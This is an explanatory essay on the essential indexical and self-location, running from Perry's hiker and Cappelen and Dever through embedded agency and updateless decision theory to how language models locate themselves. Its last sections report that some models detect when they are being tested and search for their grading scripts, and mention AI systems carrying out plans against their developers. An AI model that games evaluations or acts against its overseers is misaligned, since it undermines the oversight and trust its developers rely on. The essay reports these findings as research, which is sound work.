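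The philosopher Stephan Torre raises a similar objection. Suppose David's trousers are on fire and Susan's brain is connected to his by a wireless link she does not know about. She could make David drop and roll, and she has every reason to, but she runs for the fire extinguisher. It seems natural to say that she doesn't believe she can move David. Cappelen and Dever reply that people often do things they do not believe they can do, as when an exhausted runner finishes an ultramarathon she was sure she would not finish. They suggest that David and Susan differ in their habits, because Susan has never practised moving other people's bodies. This may be right about Susan, but it does not explain the hiker's behaviour, because he was in the habit of walking up trails all along and only his beliefs changed.

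A better sceptical answer is that the hiker lacked an ordinary belief about identity, namely that the trail before him was the Mt. Tallac trail. He was thinking of one trail in two ways without realising it, like the shopper who knew both Superman and Clark Kent. A defender of Perry will object that "the trail before him" already picks out the trail from where he stands, and that any other description would raise the same difficulty as "the bearded philosopher in Safeway".

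The sceptic can reply that the hiker could already think of the trail as the one before him, since he could see it and could have wandered up it on a whim. On this view, he learned only that it was the trail named in his guidebook. This seems right about what changed when he set off. But learning this led him to act only because he could already see the trail and walk to it. Similarly, the shopper in the Superman story can speak to Superman because Superman is standing in front of him. If the shopper had learned only that Clark Kent was also called Kal-El, he would have gone on searching.

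So the two sides also need to settle what it is to see something in front of one. In their book, Cappelen and Dever argue that even this needs no indexical. If Berit hears a sound on her left, her experience represents the sound as coming from Berit's left. Sebastián (2022), in *Conscious Perception in favour of Essential Indexicality*, objects that someone elsewhere could have an experience that feels just the same, and that many theories of perception would then give the two experiences the same content. That content cannot be "from Berit's left", since the other person's experience is not about Berit. Cappelen and Dever can reply that the two people are alike in another way, since each hears a sound as coming from his or her own left.

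Cappelen and Dever also have a more general response to cases like the hiker's. They grant, for the sake of argument, that mistakes about identity affect how we explain actions, but they set those cases aside because François is not making such a mistake. José Luis Bermúdez, who defends the essential indexical, objects that François could have had all the beliefs in the impersonal explanation and still not ducked, if he had thought he was someone else. Cappelen and Dever answer with the example of Alex, a thirsty woman who reaches for a glass of water. She would leave it alone if she believed that lifting it would cause everyone on earth to be tortured. It does not follow that every explanation of why people drink has to mention the belief that it won't, because explanations assume normal conditions.

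This is more convincing for François than for the hiker. Hardly anyone forgets who he is, but people often lose their way or lose track of the time, and explanations of what they do have to allow for that. But the hiker's case shows only that *some* explanations need a locating belief. Morgan (2023) points out in *Islands of Perspectival Thought* that the same is true of names. Someone who wants to hit Hesperus with a missile, but knows only how to aim at Phosphorus, will do nothing until he learns that they are the same planet. Indexicals therefore have a special connection with action only if something stronger is true, such as that every action needs them.

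### Why information about oneself is not enough

Prosser argues for something close to that stronger claim. He imagines a creature that lives on a line and catches food by putting out its tongue whenever a piece is a metre away. To predict when this would happen, an observer would normally need to know where both the creature and the food were. The creature needs to detect only the distance between them, for example from the time an echo takes to return. Prosser calls its representation of that distance *first-person redundant*, because the creature would gain nothing by also representing itself. People do the same when they see that a cup is within reach without first working out where they are.

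He then argues that action depends on representations of this sort. Suppose a hiker is in fact S, but all he knows about the trail is that it is to the left of a man called S. He is in the same position as a ranger who wants S to walk up the trail. To get S to move, the ranger has to do something to him, such as take his arm, and for that she must know where S is in relation to *her*. If the hiker also had to act on S, he would need to know how S is related to him. But if he knew this only as a fact about how S is related to S, he would still need another piece of information. The regress ends only when he has a first-person redundant representation, such as seeing the trail on the left.

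The argument explains why someone who had only a complete map could not use it. It does not identify what Perry's hiker gained, because he could see the trail in front of him before he set off. Prosser does not count "that" among the essential indexicals. A person can think "that noise" without any idea where the noise is coming from.

Sceptics question whether agents have to *represent* how they are related to the things they act on. A fielder catches a high ball by running so that a quantity calculated from the angle at which he sees the ball changes at a constant rate. Cappelen and Dever point out that he needs no beliefs about that quantity, as long as his body responds to it. Prosser replies that people often do consider such relations, for example when deciding which hand to reach with. He adds that people can be wrong about these relations, which he takes as a sign that they represent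 them. Someone who tried to move one object by willpower and moved another instead would have been mistaken about how she was related to each.

The philosopher Jenann Ismael makes a related point in terms of symmetry. An objective map represents all positions in the same way and is equally accurate whoever holds it. An action has to start from one of those positions, so something about the map's user must break the symmetry by connecting one position to the body that is about to move. A sceptic can accept this and add that the connection need not be a further belief, because it may lie in how the body works.

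### "I" and "now"

Morgan thinks both sides have wrongly assumed that action requires either both "I" thoughts and "now" thoughts or neither. He argues that it requires thoughts about the present time but not thoughts about oneself.

For any intentional action, one can ask why this person did it and others did not, and why they did it then and not earlier or later. In Magidor's example, the woman's intention that Oxfam receive a donation is enough to explain why she is the one who gives it. Nobody else can act on her intention, so it does not have to mention her. Timing is different, because people can act on an intention long after they form it. Suppose Morgan does his physiotherapy exercises at 12.03. Having an intention at 12.03 to do them at some time or other does not explain why he did them then. Nor does an intention to do them at 12.03, if he does not realise that it is 12.03. Morgan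 concludes that he must have thought of the time as *now*.

A sceptic who thinks the body can determine how someone carries out an intention might say it can also determine when. Something like an internal alarm could cause someone to act on the intention at 12.03 without any thought about the time. Morgan would have to show that this was not an intentional action, or that the alarm amounted to a thought about the present.

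If he is right, the professor's case cannot stand in for the hiker's, because beliefs about places need their own account. His method gives a mixed result for places. A hiker starts walking from wherever his body is, whether or not he knows where that is, so in this respect "here" resembles "I". But to follow the guidebook's advice, the hiker has to know which of its lakes he is at.

### All agents or only humans

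Cappelen and Dever's helpful god refutes only a claim about all possible agents. Prosser avoids the problem by limiting his conclusion to a class of actions that humans commonly perform. He leaves open whether a god could act merely by specifying how the world should be, though he suspects that specifying it would itself be an action requiring some awareness of oneself. Perry's claim is narrower still. De Ponte quotes him as saying that indexicals are essential to explaining action "in particular cases", and Perry thought a theory of belief should explain those cases.

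Cappelen and Dever reject the charge that nobody holds the strong version of the claim they attack. They say philosophers have repeatedly defended it. They think the weaker version, about humans, has to be tested by research into how brains produce action, because reflecting on examples cannot settle it. They guess that people often act without any indexical thoughts, but admit that this guess is also based on reflection rather than research.

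Morgan explains why human examples are hard to interpret. Adults usually know what they intend, so a woman who intends that Oxfam receive a donation will nearly always also intend to bring this about herself. That does not show that the second intention explains her action. Morgan, for example, believes "I am I" whenever he acts, but that belief explains almost none of his actions.

The two sides also mean different things by "belief". For Prosser, something has a belief if attributing that belief to it helps to explain what it does. By that standard, even the creature on the line might believe that food is a metre away. Cappelen and Dever would object to using "first-person belief" to mean any belief that is enough to produce action, because that would make it true by definition that action needs such beliefs.

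## Agents that are part of the world they model

Someone designing an artificial agent has to build whatever connects the agent's model of the world to its movements, so she can't leave open, as philosophers can, whether a locating belief or just the workings of the body gets a hiker moving. Most formal theories of rational action take that connection for granted. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant show this by comparing two imaginary agents.

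Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on a screen and affects it only through a controller, so for him it is a function that takes in button presses and returns images. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is "playing real life". She is part of her environment and made of the same material as the rest of it, and her choices are among the facts about it.

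Alexei's formal counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and picks actions with a high expected reward. No program can compute AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

Suppose Alexei's game has two identical soldiers and his controller moves one of them. He needs to find out which, but every version of the game he considers already includes an answer, because it has to specify what appears on the screen when he presses a button. In contrast, a complete description of Emmy's world might list two identical robots and everything that each will see and do, without indicating which one is Emmy. She has to add that herself before she can use the description to predict what she will see.

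Demski and Garrabrant do not compare Emmy to Perry's hiker, and the comparison is only an analogy. Emmy could not have a fully detailed map, because she is smaller than her world and the map would have to include a full model of her, including the map itself. Demski and Garrabrant allow that she might know the laws of physics and the starting conditions, which would single out her universe, but be able to work out very few of the consequences. By Lewis's definition, she would then know every true proposition, even if she could not work out what was over the next hill.

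The paper says little about self-location itself. It lists anthropic reasoning, which it describes as reasoning about how many copies of oneself exist, among the problems of modelling a world from the inside. It also notes that a large enough world may contain copies of the agent, which would leave the agent without well-defined inputs and outputs. It gives no rule for dividing credence among the copies.

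### Tiles and colours

One way to put an agent into its own model is to give it a separate hypothesis about how its experiences are connected to the world. Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, explains the idea with an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai receives a series of colours, cyan (C), magenta (M) and yellow (Y), and has to predict what comes next:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY ????

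Cai assumes that its world is a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each tile is white, black or grey, and changes according to fixed laws that depend on the tiles directly next to it. Cai also assumes that it is the black tile in the centre, so only the tiles above, below, left and right of it can affect it.

If someone told Cai the state of all nine tiles and the correct laws, Cai could calculate every later state of the grid. But it could not predict any of the colours it will see, because no tile in the model is cyan, magenta or yellow. It would also need to know which tiles produce its colours, in what order, and which shade produces which colour. Bensinger calls a hypothesis about this connection between tiles and colours a *bridge hypothesis*.

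Under his Hypothesis A, each group of four colours shows the tiles below, left, above and right, in that order. Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. The latest group, CYYY, therefore means that the tile below Cai is black and the other three are white. In the group before it, CYCM, the tile above was black. So that tile turned from white to black and back, and Hypothesis A needs complicated laws to explain why. Under these laws, neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, with exceptions for tiles between certain others.

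Hypothesis B changes the bridge by adding that a grey tile above Cai looks cyan, just as a black one does. Under this hypothesis, the tile above Cai was grey in the third group, and the only law needed is a simple one in which neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colours, but they predict different colours afterwards.

Cai can therefore make its physics simpler by making its bridge more complex, but Bensinger warns against going too far in either direction. If Cai allowed bridges of any complexity, it could decide that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate link from each of the apricot's atoms to some complex experience. If it accepted only the simplest bridges, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own experiences.

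A bridge hypothesis differs slightly from the belief the hiker lacks, because it concerns how tiles become colours for Cai, which takes its own location for granted. The hiker already knows how lakes look and needs to work out where he is. Another of Bensinger's examples is closer to Perry's supermarket case. People learned about neurons by looking inside other people's heads, and then had to realise that a similar organ was doing their own thinking.

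A sceptic might prefer to build the bridge into the machine, much as agents in Cappelen and Dever's action inventory model act without beliefs about themselves. Bensinger objects that designers are not certain how a system's experiences arise from its hardware, and that the hardware may change. If the bridge were fixed and wrong, the system could never correct it. This is a good reason to give a revisable bridge to a system that reasons about its own construction, though a simple creature that catches food a metre away can do without one. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a separate bridge is the right structure, and say that we don't imagine babies learning this way.

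### Two robots

A small example shows what self-location is worth to an agent that already has a complete model. The model contains two robots, A and B. If A turns left, it gains 10. If B turns left, it loses 20. A robot that stays where it is gets 0. Suppose a robot has this model, cares only about its own result and has a credence *p* that it is A. The value to it of turning left is

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20.

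The robot should turn only if *p* is greater than 2/3. If it follows Elga's principle and gives the two positions equal credence, turning has an expected value of −5, so it stays. If it then finds a serial number on its arm that the model lists as A's, *p* rises to almost 1 and the expected value of turning rises to almost 10. The model already included the serial number, so the robot has learned nothing new about what the world contains, but it now has a reason to turn.

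Now suppose that both robots run the same program, receive the same input and care about their combined result. They will then make the same choice. If they turn left, A gains 10 and B loses 20, for a total of −10. If they stay, the total is 0. They should stay, and neither needs to assign probabilities to being A or B to decide this.

Such a credence could even do harm. If the program made each robot 90% confident of being A and concerned only with its own result, each would assign turning left an expected value of 7. Both would turn left, and together they would lose 10.

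### Choosing for every copy

The second calculation is an example of *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai treats the physical world as a program that runs the agent's program somewhere inside it. When the agent receives an input, it looks for every place where the world runs the agent's program with that input. It then works out what would follow from each possible output and chooses the one with the best results overall. As *Another attempt to explain UDT* puts it, "You're all your copies at once," so someone who wakes not knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday can act as if it were both.

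The theory is called updateless because the agent does not discard possibilities that its input has ruled out. In one of Dai's examples, an agent has $100 and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent can choose to hand over the $100. If it lands tails, the agent receives $10,000 only if a reliable predictor expects that it would have paid on heads. An agent that pays ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, averaging $5,050, while one that refuses has $100 either way. Dai's agent therefore pays even after seeing heads, when it will get nothing in return. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents that follow the two most common decision theories refuse at that point, though they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay before the toss.

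The approach also works when the copies see different things. Suppose robot A sees a red light and robot B a green one. The best rule is to turn left on red and stay on green, which gains 10. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a version that compares all such rules before any input arrives and then follows the best one. Comparing whole rules matters if, for example, the robots win only by turning in different directions. A program that considers each light separately has no reason to prefer left or right for either, but a complete rule can assign left to one light and right to the other.

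This supports the sceptics, because each robot does what suits its position without concluding "I am A". But the program still has to find itself in its model. Dai's world-program runs the agent as a labelled part, whereas a description of atoms has no such labels. An agent with only that description would need something like a bridge hypothesis to recognise every place where its program is running.

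The robots in the example with identical inputs also don't need to know which robot they are only because they care about the total. A robot that wants only its own gain can't tell which outcomes it prefers until it knows which robot it is. This fits Adlam's view that credences among duplicates reflect how much they care about one another.

Dai left open how an agent should estimate the logical consequences of its own output and how to translate people's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. *Embedded Agency* adds that the theory makes sense only if an agent's earlier self could foresee every situation, but a realistic agent has to think of new possibilities as it goes along. The number of rules also grows very quickly with the number of inputs. With two possible outputs, there are 1,024 rules for ten inputs and more than 10^30 for a hundred.

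### A map without a marker

*Self-Awareness*, a proposal for testing language models that a researcher wrote at OpenAI in July 2022, itself makes the comparison with a map. It describes a hypothetical model, OracleBot, that predicts text and has read a great deal about itself. OracleBot can answer questions about what OracleBot is and should do, but none of this affects its behaviour. Its mind is like a detailed map of the world "in which there is no 'you are here' marker". This is very close to the example of Lingens lost in the library, though the proposal does not mention Perry or Lewis.

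In the proposal's terms, OracleBot has *self-knowledge* but lacks *self-location*. If a model locates itself correctly, learning that it should do something leads it to do it, whereas learning that some other model should do it only gives it another fact. So asking a model who it is would not be a sufficient test of self-location.

One suggested test uses an imaginary company that edits its next model's training data, replacing the personal details of anyone who requests privacy with a standard phrase. The training data describes this policy and later mentions that a certain person has made such a request. If the model then begins to predict the phrase in text about that person, it has probably connected the information about the company's model with its own task.

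Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum, have debated whether this distinction matters. One contributor distinguishes a system's world model, which if perfect would cover the whole history of the universe in physical detail, from indexical information about where and when the system is in that history. On this view, a system needs both kinds of information to carry out plans against its developers, and some safety proposals try to keep it unsure of its situation.

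The two robots need indexical information even if neither has a conscious feeling of being one robot rather than the other. The credence *p* can be a number stored in a robot's memory, and changing it changes which way the robot goes. A physicalist objection is that a perfect world model would already predict how every part of every system responds, so a conscious feeling of being one of those systems could not change anything, and indexical information is either irrelevant or just more knowledge of the physical world. An outside observer could use the model to predict the change in the robot's direction, but the robot still cannot choose well without knowing which of the predicted robots it is.

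Another contributor accepts the distinction but wants to drop the metaphysics. A decision procedure runs on particular hardware, receives information through particular sensors and acts through particular machinery. It benefits from information about how these fit into their surroundings, whether or not anything is conscious. This formulation is better, and it suits Perry, who identified belief states by their role in explaining action. The contributor also suggests that animals first learn mostly about their own surroundings, while a language model may learn mostly things that are true regardless of where one is until late in its training.

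### What "I" refers to for a language model

The hiker knows whom he means by "I". For a language model, the rule that "I" refers to the speaker is not enough, because it is unclear what the speaker is. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, lists several candidates:

- the abstract model, meaning the network's design and the numbers it learned in training
- the process running that model in one or more data centres, which may serve many users at once
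- the single instance of that process that is serving this user
- the model together with the stored state of one conversation

Shanahan thinks there is no need to choose a single referent for "I", because context often shows which is meant. If a model says "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve", the word has to refer to something that outlasts the conversation. If a user complains that the model said something different a few minutes ago in another window, the model can reasonably deny having said it, and "I" then has to refer to something confined to the present conversation. Shanahan deliberately leaves out systems that use tools or remember earlier conversations, so agents that do both may need further candidates.

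Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested the narrower question of whether a model can tell its own messages from other people's. They took 150 short, neutral texts and presented each one as the model's own earlier message, as the user's, or as a system message, which is where developers usually put instructions. Only the label and its formatting differed. They asked the model who had written each text. Of 25 open models, seven answered "you" noticeably more often for messages labelled as their own. Among models answering without written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B showed the clearest result, giving that answer with a probability of 0.77 for messages labelled as its own and at most 0.07 for the others.

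In 13 of the models, including all seven, the researchers found a pattern of activity that distinguished the model's own messages from others. When they removed this pattern in six of the seven, those models stopped claiming their messages as their own. When they added it to a user's message, the models became more likely to claim that message.

The question is weak evidence of self-location because a model could match the assistant label to one of the answers, "You (the AI assistant)", much as OracleBot answers questions about OracleBot. A guessing game that Li and colleagues added is more informative. In the game, the writer of a message announces that they have chosen a secret number. Without being asked who wrote the message, the model should tell the other player to go ahead if the message is its own, and guess if it is the user's. Some of the models played the right role, and editing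 the internal pattern could switch them to the other one. But the researchers wrote the messages themselves, so a message is the model's "own" only in the sense that the conversation labels it that way.

Other researchers study whether models can detect when they are being tested. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* summarises findings by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety. The rate of such awareness was 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Some models also searched for the scripts that would grade them.

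A model that notices a grading script is like a hiker who notices a signpost. But a tester could copy a real user's request exactly and run the same model on it in the same way. Like the duplicate hikers at the two lakes, the model could not then determine from its input whether it was in a test or in real use.
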